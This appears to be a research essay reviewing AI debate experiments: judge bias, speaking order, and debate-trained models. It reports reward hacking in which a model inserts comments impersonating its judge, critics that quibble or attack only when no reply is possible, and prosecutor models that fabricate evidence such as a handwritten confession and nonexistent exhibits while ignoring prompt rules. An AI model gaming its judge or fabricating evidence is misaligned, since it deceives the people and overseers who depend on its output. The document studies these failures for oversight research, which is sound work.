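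Carro and colleagues also tested whether models argue better for what they already think. They used Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. Overall, in simultaneous debates, o3 rated +111, Claude Sonnet 4 +13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88. They then recalculated the ratings with each model split into two competitors, one arguing for its prior view and one arguing against it. All four models rated higher when arguing for their prior view. In sequential debates the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and larger for the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with o3 when both argued for their own views, but it finished far behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against them. Consultants also won more often when their stance matched their prior view, whether they chose the stance or the researchers assigned it.

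Carro and colleagues read this as support for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but their next result makes that reading less certain. They gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's prior view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the prior view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though debaters lost more often with those arguments.

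Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one rejects takes extra effort, as lying does for people, and that the effort produces more elaborate arguments. They are unsure whether this applies to AI. The extra effort might explain why the arguments are better, but not why they lose.

I think the more likely explanation is that the judge already agreed with the other side. Many of the scenarios raise questions that almost anybody would answer the same way, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, or whether a courtroom judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. The four debaters tended to put the same moral rules first, and the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably shares them. A debater arguing against its own view would then usually be arguing against the judge's view too, and could lose even with the better case. The experiment can't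 settle this because nobody asked the judge for its opinion before the debates, but Carro and colleagues say that its prior beliefs probably played a substantial role in its verdicts.

### The advantage of speaking second

In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument and gets the last word. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so an unbiased judge would give the second speaker about 145 wins. The second speaker won far more than chance would explain in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini.

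Some of this may come from how the debaters got their stances. The first speaker chose a side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's prior view. Models often switched to the stance this imaginary judge would like. They rarely switched without the description, which suggests that in chosen-side debate a model's choice depends a good deal on what it knows about the judge. The first speaker therefore often took the stance that models usually reject, and the second speaker got the one they usually favour. The real judge did not have the personality described. If both models in a pair switched, changing who spoke first would not have corrected for this, because the second speaker would have held the favoured stance both times.

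Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two formats on questions with known answers and found no significant difference in how often the judge was right. They measured the judge's accuracy, not the second speaker's win rate, so this doesn't directly contradict the other result, but it suggests that speaking order matters less when researchers assign the sides at random.

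### What swapping sides can remove

At least four things can make one side win more often between equal debaters.

| Source of the asymmetry | Why one side wins more | Does swapping remove it in self-play? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The evidence supports one answer | No |
| The judge's prior opinion | The judge needs less persuading | No |
| The debater's prior opinion | The model argues better for what it would say anyway | No |
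| Speaking order | The last speaker gets no reply | Yes, on average |

Researchers usually swap sides to compare debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* points out that some answers are easier to defend than others, so the fair way to compare two models is to have each argue both answers and average the results. But in self-play both debaters are the same model. If that model favours school uniforms, the copy that opposes them argues against its own view, and this remains true when the copies swap sides.

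Swapping helps with speaking order, as Irving and colleagues intended. Kenton and colleagues found that judges are also often biased towards a particular position in the transcript, more so in debate than in other formats. Showing the judge both orders did not remove this bias and only made the average less noisy, so they conclude that randomizing the order of the answers is enough.

The three remaining sources are hard to tell apart because they usually favour the same side. Kenton and colleagues' debater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the correct answer by itself on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions on subjects such as mathematics and logic, and 71% of the questions with images. The side it favoured was therefore the true one on most questions. A judge that learned from similar text will often favour that side too. If one side of such a question wins 90% of its debates, we can't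 tell from the win rate alone which of the three sources is responsible.

### Should the true side win?

A supporter of debate as a training method could accept all of this and reply that the asymmetry is what makes debate useful. If true answers are easier to defend, they will win more often, and if training moves a model towards winning answers, it will move it towards the truth. On this view, stance drift is an improvement, and an even split would be a bad sign because it would mean that the judge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

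The mathematics in the previous section weakens one step of this reply, since a model trained on assigned sides need not drift towards the side that wins more. Even if it does, the reply holds only if the true side wins because it is true.

The best evidence that the true side tends to win comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't seen the story and had to rely on the debaters, who could quote from it. A program marked which quotations were genuine. Both debaters were copies of the same model, so the judge's accuracy is the true side's win rate, which was 76% with a language model as the judge and 88% with human judges.

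These judges had little prior opinion to rely on. Given only the question and the two answers, the language model picked the right answer 48% of the time and the human judges 60%. Because the language model started at about chance, it couldn't have reached 76% after the debates by repeating what it already thought.

The researchers also ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models. Some debaters wrote several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated as most persuasive. Debaters received higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. This matters for the reply because debate training should make debaters more persuasive. In consultancy, the same kind of selection had the opposite effect because there was no opponent. It helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those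 defending right ones, and the judge became less accurate.

This result has two caveats. First, the judge could trust the marked quotations. Without them, the debater on the wrong side could have made up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have had no way to tell. Second, the debaters' developers had already trained them to be honest, among other things, so part of the true side's advantage may come from the model being bad at lying. Rewarding it for winning could make it better at lying.

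Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters could. They too found that every debater did better when defending the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the correct side won most debates, but debate helped the judges little or not at all compared with answering alone. GPT-3.5 became somewhat more accurate with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, became less accurate.

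Kenton and colleagues also separated truth from the debater's own opinion by looking at debates where the answer the model would have given was wrong. Judges were less accurate in these debates than in those where the model's own answer was right, though the questions may have been harder. They were still much better at rejecting the wrong answer than when a lone consultant argued for it. So a debater can win when arguing against its own mistaken view, which gives the reply some support.

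Even if the true side wins 76% of debates, a model could still drift towards the wrong answer on many questions. The true side might win about three debates in four on every question, or it might nearly always win on three questions out of four and nearly always lose on the fourth. If the judges in the story experiment were even roughly as consistent as Claude 3.5 Haiku was on the moral questions, the second possibility is closer to what happened. A model that drifted towards the winning side would then become more accurate on most questions and more firmly wrong on the rest.

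### Judges who already have an opinion

In 2026 Carro's group asked judges what they thought before each debate, which it had not done in its earlier experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on little-known topics in science and technology. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research.

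The researchers gave some language-model judges a correct or false general belief about the topic in their instructions. One false belief was that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Here is how often various judges picked the true statement before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a correct belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
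| Claude Sonnet 4, given no belief | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, given no belief | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, given no belief | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The first two rows show that a win rate can depend heavily on what the judge is told to believe. The same model judged the same debates, and the true side won either 93% or 8% of them depending on one belief in the judge's instructions.

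On the log-odds scale from the previous section, the average of the two groups' values measures how far the judge leans towards the truth whatever its belief, and half the difference between them measures the effect of the belief. Reading the debate increased the effect of the belief from 2.13 to 2.54. It did not increase the lean towards the truth, which was 0.24 before the debate and 0.11 afterwards.

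This is an extreme case and partly an artificial one, because the instructions told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Some of the effect may come from the judge following the first instruction. Results also varied between models. With a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% correct to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, the largest improvement among the commercial models. The false side still won about four out of five of the debates Gemini judged.

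Using several judges didn't fix this when the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When they discussed a debate in groups of three, judges in the minority gave up a correct view 25.8% of the time and a wrong view 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the reverse pattern, though the contrast was statistically clear only in panels of seven.

The results from human judges support the reply more strongly. The judges started out wrong more often than right, and the debates raised their accuracy to 57.6%, so their prior opinions can't explain why the true side won. Hearing from a consultant didn't improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The false side still won 42% of the debates, which is a high error rate for verdicts that would be used in training. To explain the gap between human and model judges, the researchers propose that debate helps most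 when the judge learns something new from it, and helps less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. The language models' training data probably included most of these facts already. This explanation also fits the story experiment, where the judge could learn what happened only from the debaters.

### Judges who check the arguments

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a judge's verdict matches the truth when the judge has read the arguments and can see the whole problem. They used proposer-critic debate, but the critic could agree with the proposed solution, so the experiment doesn't measure how often two mirrored sides win. The judge was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters, and the problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

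Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two. The three gains over consultancy were 14 to 16 points in macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The gain for a pair of Qwen models on programming shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions.

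Elasky and colleagues trace this to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. They reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, it did so 91% to 100% of the time with a critic. In one of the failed pairings, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged the larger gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell from 67% to 82% without a critic to between 16% and 31% with one, as the judge began summarising the argument instead of testing it.

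Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, we can't tell which condition matters more. Still, the result shows that a weak judge with full access to the problem can pick the correct side, but can also stop checking as soon as it reads an argument.

### When a high win rate means that an answer is true

A high win rate is good evidence for an answer if the judge began with no opinion or the opposite one, and the debate provided something the judge could check. The story experiment meets both conditions. The human judges in the 2026 experiment meet the first, and they favoured the true answer by a smaller margin.

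If the judge would have picked the same answer without reading the debate, the win rate mostly reflects the judge's prior opinion. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before reading the debate, so a debater whose views drifted towards its verdicts would probably become more accurate. But the debater would only be learning the judge's existing answers, and on questions where the judge is confidently wrong, the false side can win almost every time.

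Before training starts, a trainer can check whether the judge's existing views are deciding the debates. One test is to ask the judge each question without a debate and compare its answers with its verdicts after one. If it opposes school uniforms 80% of the time on its own and 83% of the time after a debate, the arguments have added very little to the win rate. Another test is to show the same debates to a judge that leans the other way. If the winner changes, the win rate reflects the judge's views rather than the arguments.

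The second test matters most for questions like uniforms, where people disagree about values as well as facts and there may be no correct answer for the debates to favour. The reply that drift is an improvement does not apply to these questions. A model that drifted towards the winning side would be moving towards the opinion of whichever judge the trainer picked, and if the trainer used one judge for the whole run, that opinion would tilt every debate on the question the same way.

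## What models trained by debate have been found to do

Few research teams have published results from training language models by debate. In the two earliest runs, from 2023 and 2024, the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the cancellation argument applies directly. In the 2026 runs, one player proposed an answer and another attacked it. No team reported asking a model for its own view on the same questions before and after it practised arguing both sides. The runs do show which habits debate training builds and give some hints about what happens to a model's answers.

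### Anthropic's run with mirrored rewards

Anthropic's 2023 experiment is the closest match to the setup in the cancellation argument because it gave equal and opposite rewards for the two assigned answers. In it, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2 on 1,586 questions and tested it on 500 others.

The debaters got better at winning, with later versions earning higher Elo ratings. Picking the most convincing of several arguments raised the ratings further. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought that training had taught the model to find better evidence for whichever answer it had to defend. The amount of quoted text stayed about the same.

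In another version of the run, he trained the judge alongside the debaters by showing it the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. This gain came from improvement in the judge, because each figure averages over debaters of every strength, and the judge's accuracy did not clearly depend on how good the debaters were.

In self-play, these figures are also the true side's win rates, so although the model argued both sides equally often, the true side won about three debates in four. The true side may have won far more often on the training questions. Radhakrishnan trained a second judge on the correct answers without any arguments. It did no better on new questions after training (67.2% before, 67.0% after), and he concluded that it had only memorised the training answers. The judge that read the debates was trained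 on the same questions, so it could also have memorised the answers and picked the true side whatever the debaters wrote.

In theory, even this should not by itself change the debater's own view, because a constant reward for one side cancels out on fresh samples. The run used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that normally estimates a baseline from the prompt, which here includes the assigned answer.

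Nobody reported checking this prediction. The debater could read the whole passage, so it would have been simple to ask it the 500 held-out questions under a neutral prompt, before and after training, and count how often it picked each answer.

### Comparing speeches for the same side

Arnesen and colleagues balanced the two sides more strictly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, adapted to read long texts, on the same kind of reading questions. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts so that its stated confidence would match its accuracy. It could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

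The main training method was a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, it makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers built the pairs like this:

1. The program picks one debater, say the one defending answer A, and has it write two opening speeches. The opponent writes one.
2. Each of A's opening speeches starts a separate version of the debate. In each version, A's debater writes two closing speeches.
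3. The judge reads the four finished debates and gives its confidence in A after each. A closing speech gets the score of its own debate, and an opening speech gets the average of the two debates it appears in.
4. This yields three pairs of speeches for A, one pair of openings and two pairs of closings. The program then does the same for B.

Each question therefore contributed three pairs for A and three for B, for a total of 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The researchers collected a second batch of the same size from the partly trained model, then retrained on both batches.

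This method gives both sides the same number of training examples, even when one side wins much more often. Suppose A's two closing speeches leave the judge 90% and 80% confident in A. Both win, but training still favours the first. If B's two closing speeches leave the judge 10% and 20% confident in B, both lose, but training still favours the second.

The training signal can still be stronger for one side than the other, because in this variant of DPO it depends on the gap between the two speeches' scores. With the researchers' settings, a gap of 10 percentage points sets a target of about 67% preference for the better speech, and a gap of 40 points sets a target of about 94%. If the quality of a speech affects its score more for B than for A, the model gets a stronger training signal from arguing B.

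Some of the training was also imitation, which can flatten a model's view if it carries over to neutral prompts. Before using DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,574 speeches from debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. The DPO stage added a little more imitation of the better speeches, with a weight of 0.005. In both stages, the prompts identified the answer each speech defended, so any flattening was probably small.

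The training made the model a better debater. After the imitation stage, it won 31% of its debates against other versions saved during training, and by the end it won 67%. The final version beat the imitation-only version in 82.5% of their debates.

The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the final model, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for this. The final model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The final model doesn't seem to have exploited one judge's quirks, because the debaters' win rates were very similar when the judge was GPT-4o, which had no training as a debate judge (a correlation of 0.98).

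Arnesen and colleagues measured the debater's own answers once, to sort the questions by difficulty. They let the model trained only by imitation choose which answer to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. They do not report repeating this measurement with the final model.

Measuring the model's choices again after training would be informative because the judge did not always agree with the model's original choice. When the model had chosen the correct answer, the judge agreed in 82.5% of debates. When it had chosen the wrong answer, the judge picked the correct one in 65.7% of debates, so the model's preferred answer usually lost. If training moved the model towards the winning answers, it would now choose the correct answer more than 66% of the time. If training weakened its preferences, the figure would fall towards 50%.

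As the researchers point out, the measure has a weakness because they had trained this model to defend answers rather than find them. Its choice may partly reflect which answer looks easier to argue for. Asking it a neutral question several times would be better. The code is public and the model is small, so someone could retrain it and ask both kinds of question without designing a new experiment.

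### Consultants also practised both sides

Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, using the same method but without an opponent. Each consultant defended the correct answer half the time, as the debaters did, but the results were quite different.

| | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the judge | Win rate rose from 31% to 67% | Judge persuaded 36% of the time at first, about 50% at the end |
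| Change in judge accuracy | Up 4 points | No clear change |
| Change in quoted words | Up 96% | Down 70% |
| Agreement between the two judges on win rates | Correlation of 0.98 | Correlation of 0.51 |

The fall in quoted words is barely statistically significant because the consultants varied so much. The evidence of repetition is clearer, since 98% of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. The weak correlation suggests that the consultants learned to please one particular judge.

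This is the best available evidence that balanced practice doesn't determine which habits a model picks up. Both kinds of model argued for correct and incorrect answers equally often, but one learned to quote more and the other learned to repeat itself. Either habit could support either answer, so practice on the opposite answer didn't cancel it. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes superficial tricks less rewarding, since a speech without evidence looks worse next to one that has some.

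The opponent's replies seem to have mattered less than its presence. Across all versions of the consultant, a judge who read a single consultant was right 68% of the time. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two consultants who argued for opposite answers raised this to 72%, and letting the judge read both together raised it to 75%. When the two sides could answer each other in a debate, the judge was right 77% of the time. The researchers also trained debaters who gave only one speech each, with nothing to reply to, and the judge was just as accurate. So a debater could do well in this setup without learning to respond to the other side's case. This gives trainers less reason to hope that answering objections will by itself keep a model's views balanced.

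### Proposers and critics

The main runs from 2026 no longer assigned models an answer to argue for. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these. Its team at Google DeepMind includes several researchers who also wrote the 2024 comparison of debate formats. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the rewards come from a language model. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

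The team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Using the same weights for both roles, the model writes a solution as the proposer and a short critique of that solution as the critic. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is the remaining share, so six votes out of eight for the proposer give rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic.

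At its best, the model trained this way solved 74.7% of held-out problems. A model trained with the same judge but no critic peaked at 72.6%, and a model rewarded by an answer key peaked at 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the small 2-point gain from the critic is real at 99.87%, but they admit this is too confident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

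Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar gap in training without an opponent, where the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%.

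In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored, and it soon won on almost every problem. The team restored the balance by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training with current models will end in judge hacking by default.

A smaller run from the same year, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on competition mathematics, mostly with a much weaker Llama model as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes called the solution correct in its first critique and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's share of correct solutions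 kept rising.

The Qwen run used role-centred advantages, which help explain this. The program subtracted each role's average reward over eight debates on the same problem from its reward in each debate. If the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only one solution in eight, the proposer's average reward is 0.125, so the accepted solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each rejected one gets −0.125. The proposer still learns to solve problems if the accepted solutions are correct a little more often than the rejected ones. If the judge rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing from that problem.

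As with the losing side in assigned-side debate, frequent defeats should slow the proposer down but shouldn't teach the model that its solutions are wrong. The evidence is thin because the published curves come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why its trainers limited the length of its reasoning, which left room for improvement.

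### When the reward and the prompt disagree

When a model is assigned sides to debate, a trainer might hope that the prompt keeps the model's debating separate from its other behavior. Kenton and colleagues ran two tests relevant to how firmly a prompt controls a model during training.

In one experiment, the critic was given one of two prompts. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that changed the answer. The other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Under both prompts, the critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. With either prompt, it came to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but also to quibble about how the problem was worded.

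In the other test, the proposer was told to give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, making unexplained leaps of logic and occasionally saying openly that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. Its accuracy started much lower than usual but climbed to about the usual peak, and late in training its solutions looked like those of a model with the ordinary prompt. Solving the problem was presumably an easier way to convince the judge.

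An instruction in the prompt doesn't determine how a model will respond to that prompt after training. A debater assigned a side has less incentive to ignore its instruction, because it is rewarded for defending the assigned answer. But a prompt that asks for honest arguments won't keep the arguments honest if the judge rewards dishonest ones. With a weaker judge, the critic in the DeepMind experiments invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem.

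Kenton and colleagues trained the model directly on each prompt they tested, so their tests don't show whether training under one prompt changes what the model does under a prompt it wasn't trained on.

### What proposal accuracy can tell us

In these runs, the share of correct proposals comes closest to measuring the model's own view, because the proposer answers each problem without being told which answer to defend (except in the test with the misleading prompt). The teams track this share throughout training, on problems the model hasn't practised. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, treats it as the main measure, ahead of the judge's accuracy.

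The measurement isn't quite neutral, because the DeepMind prompt warns the proposer that an opponent will search its solution for errors and that it must convince a judge, possibly a less capable one. A model might answer differently without the warning. Accuracy also treats all wrong answers the same, so a model could switch from one wrong answer to another without changing its score.

By this measure, debate training did change the model's answers. Kenton and colleagues report that the judge model got 66.7% of the held-out problems right by itself. The model they trained started slightly below that and peaked at 74.7%, a rise of at least 8 points. This doesn't contradict the cancellation argument, because the training rewarded the proposals themselves. In assigned-side debate, any effect on the model's unprompted answers could come only from practice at defending answers it was given.

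Splitting the batch equally between proposer and critic also doesn't produce the equal split between possible answers that the cancellation argument requires. If the model's own answer to a problem is 204, it usually defends 204 as the proposer and usually attacks 204 as the critic. It gets no practice arguing for 210 or any other particular answer.

Even so, the critic's training is a weak test of whether arguing a side affects the model's own answers. By the later stages, most of the solutions that the critic attacked were correct. If attacking them had made the model doubt correct answers in general, its own accuracy should have fallen. It didn't visibly fall, and the version with a trained critic reached the higher peak and kept it for longer. But the same batches also rewarded the model for convincing solutions, which could have repaired any damage. Kenton and colleagues list interference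 between the roles as a possible drawback of sharing weights. Separate weights would avoid it but take twice the memory.

A cleaner comparison would keep the proposer's training the same and leave the critic untrained. Existing results from this comparison are inconsistent. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that using a fixed critic worked no better than using none, so they concluded that training the critic is essential.

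Arcadia Alignment simulated training without changing any weights. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated the effect of selecting, out of several at a time, the one that scored best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way made them less accurate without a critic and more accurate with an ordinary critic. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well, to simulate a better critic, made no significant difference to the solutions' accuracy.

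This experiment used only 28 questions, and the researchers say it couldn't have detected a small benefit. If a fixed critic is good enough, developers could leave the attacking role out of training. The model would then learn from only one of the two roles, so the cancellation argument wouldn't apply.

The subject matter also limits what these results show. A model may change its answer to a mathematics problem because it has become better at mathematics, which would look like a change in its own view but have nothing to do with which side it had practised. Kenton and colleagues also warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that only sound plausible when the question is subjective, and they don't know whether the benefits they found would hold for such questions.

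In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a third kind of debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The models had only 1 billion parameters, and the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. This suggests that debate training is hard to get right, but it provides little evidence about the effects of arguing both sides, because the prover and the estimator had separate weights and no single model learned from both roles.

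### Nobody has published a direct test

A search in October 2026 found no training run that measured a model's neutral stances before and after it practised arguing both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which appeared that month, mentions three debate-training projects in its review of earlier work: the run by Arnesen and colleagues and the two mathematics runs. These three and Anthropic's run compare as follows.

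| Run | Roles | What the training rewarded | Measurement of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Assigned answers, both trained | The judge's score for the assigned answer minus its score for the other | None reported |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Assigned answers, equal numbers of pairs | The better of two speeches for the same answer | Once, before preference training |
| Kenton and colleagues | Proposer and critic | The share of the judge's votes | Accuracy of proposals throughout |
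| Qwen run | Proposer and critic | Each role's reward minus the average for that role | Accuracy of proposals throughout |

Of the four runs, two used mirrored sides and the other two tracked the model's own answers, but none did both. All four used questions with known answers.

Other studies have measured models' opinions before or during debates without training the models. Carro and colleagues recorded their debaters' views on moral questions beforehand, but they were testing how well the models argued. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) is more relevant here. It had groups of two or three models, sometimes copies of the same model, discuss 50 opinion questions from an international survey collection. After each turn, it measured how far a model's position had moved, using the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

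Those shifts happen within a conversation and don't change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts from the old position. To measure the effect of training in the same way, a researcher could record the same probabilities under a neutral prompt before the first debate and after the last, with the transcripts removed. Any difference would then have to come from the weights.

The early teams, Anthropic and Arnesen et al., wanted debate to help a judge reach better verdicts, which helps explain the gap in the research. The 2026 teams care about the model's answers, but they began with mathematics and programming because they could check those answers against a key.

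## Models trained to persuade for one side only

Testing the cancellation argument also requires evidence that one-sided training changes a model's view. Two recent experiments trained models to persuade without ever arguing the other side. Neither measured the model's own view of the cases it argued, but one found that the training made the model worse at judging facts.

### A prosecutor with no opponent

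In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to prosecute cases from records of trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a numbered list of evidence that the prosecutor can see but the juror can't. This is consultancy with a fixed side, since the model always argues for conviction.

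A game has three rounds. After each speech, the juror, a larger language model, replies and gives its probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability from start to finish, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B this way for 100 steps on 1,121 cases, and kept another 100 for testing. They used a neutral juror, which starts at 50%, and a stubborn one, which starts at 10% and is instructed to demand overwhelming evidence.

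The prosecutor was prompted to be honest. The juror was warned that the prosecutor might leave things out but told that any evidence it revealed was true, so a juror who followed these instructions had no reason to doubt an invented exhibit.

Both models became very persuasive. Before training, the 4B model raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 49 percentage points on average, and the 8B model by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, to an average of 96%. With an average that high, few of the weaker cases can have left the juror in doubt.

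Wei and colleagues sorted persuasive tactics into 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned, meaning deceptive or coercive. These include inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, misstating the burden of proof, and telling the juror what probability to hold. The average number of different misaligned strategies used per game rose by more than 25%. This average leaves out most of the change because it counts each strategy only once per game, however often the model uses it. Against the stubborn juror, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. A 4B model trained against that juror fabricated something in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games for one trained against the neutral juror.

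In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The juror was at 45% after the first speech, and the trained 4B model wrote in its reasoning that the case still lacked direct proof. In its next speech, it produced a handwritten confession ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell.") and surveillance video from the pub. In a forgery case, the trained 8B model cited three numbered exhibits that weren't on the list.

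The same model that played the juror also counted the misaligned strategies. People who checked its verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them. The fabrications also increased when the models tried to persuade a buyer to view a house and when they gave a patient nutrition advice, two tasks they had never trained on.

In 8,800 games, after adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt, distorting evidence, fabricating it and dictating the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final probability of guilt. Logical argument was also positively associated with it. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could reinforce whichever tactics the model found first. Before training, listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced their use by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model, but the benefit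 faded as training went on. The models used forbidden strategies even though their reasoning referred to the rules.

### Asking the model to check its own claims

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the trained models could recognise their fabrications. They did this separately for the 4B and 8B models:

1. They took three versions of the model, from before training, from step 50 and from step 100, and extracted 100 fabricated claims from the speeches of each.
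2. They asked every version about all three sets of claims, so that later versions judged the same claims as earlier ones.
3. They asked in two ways. The direct question gave the model the case background and the evidence list, with no role to play, and asked whether the claim was a true, accurate fact about the case. The in-role question replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabrication. The judge then interrupted to ask about the claim and required a truthful answer.

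The error rate was the share of fabricated claims that the model accepted as true. On any set of claims, later versions made more errors than earlier ones, so training had made the models worse at spotting fabrications. The models also made more errors when playing a role than when asked directly. Fabrications written by later versions were easier to spot, presumably because they were bolder.

The decline is visible because every version judged the same fixed sets of claims. If each had judged only its own claims, a version that had become worse at fact-checking could have appeared to improve because its fabrications were bolder.

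The direct question matters most for the cancellation argument because it assigns the model no side. Training under a prosecutor's prompt changed answers to a neutral prompt, which is carry-over in the sense used here. But those answers were about what was on a list the models were given, and Wei and colleagues don't report asking their models whether they thought the defendants were guilty.

The errors also have more than one possible explanation. Every claim in the test was a fabrication, so the right answer was always "false". A model that had become more inclined to answer "true" to any claim would have got the same score as one that had become worse at checking. All the claims came from a prosecutor, so most probably pointed towards guilt. The model might have become more willing to accept only incriminating claims, while still rejecting false alibis.

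Some of the claims may also have been borderline. The example Wei and colleagues print comes from an 1804 murder trial that followed rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith: "No one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd." Under their own auditing instructions, statements about missing evidence don't count as false claims.

### Deception or hallucination?

Wei and colleagues count a fabrication as deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support the claim but presents it anyway, and as hallucination if the model doesn't recognise this. They conclude that both occur, since the models caught some of the fabricated claims in the test and accepted others.

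The errors on the direct question are reasonable evidence of hallucination. The extra errors the model makes in role are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues read them as a sign that pressure makes a model hallucinate more, but a model still playing the prosecutor might also be lying to the judge.

Both explanations also assume that the model's later answer shows what it recognised when it wrote the claim. In its reasoning in the stolen-clothes case, the model worked out what sort of evidence would convince the juror and then said it had some. It didn't check the list or mention deceiving anyone. Indifference to whether the evidence existed fits this at least as well as deception or hallucination does.

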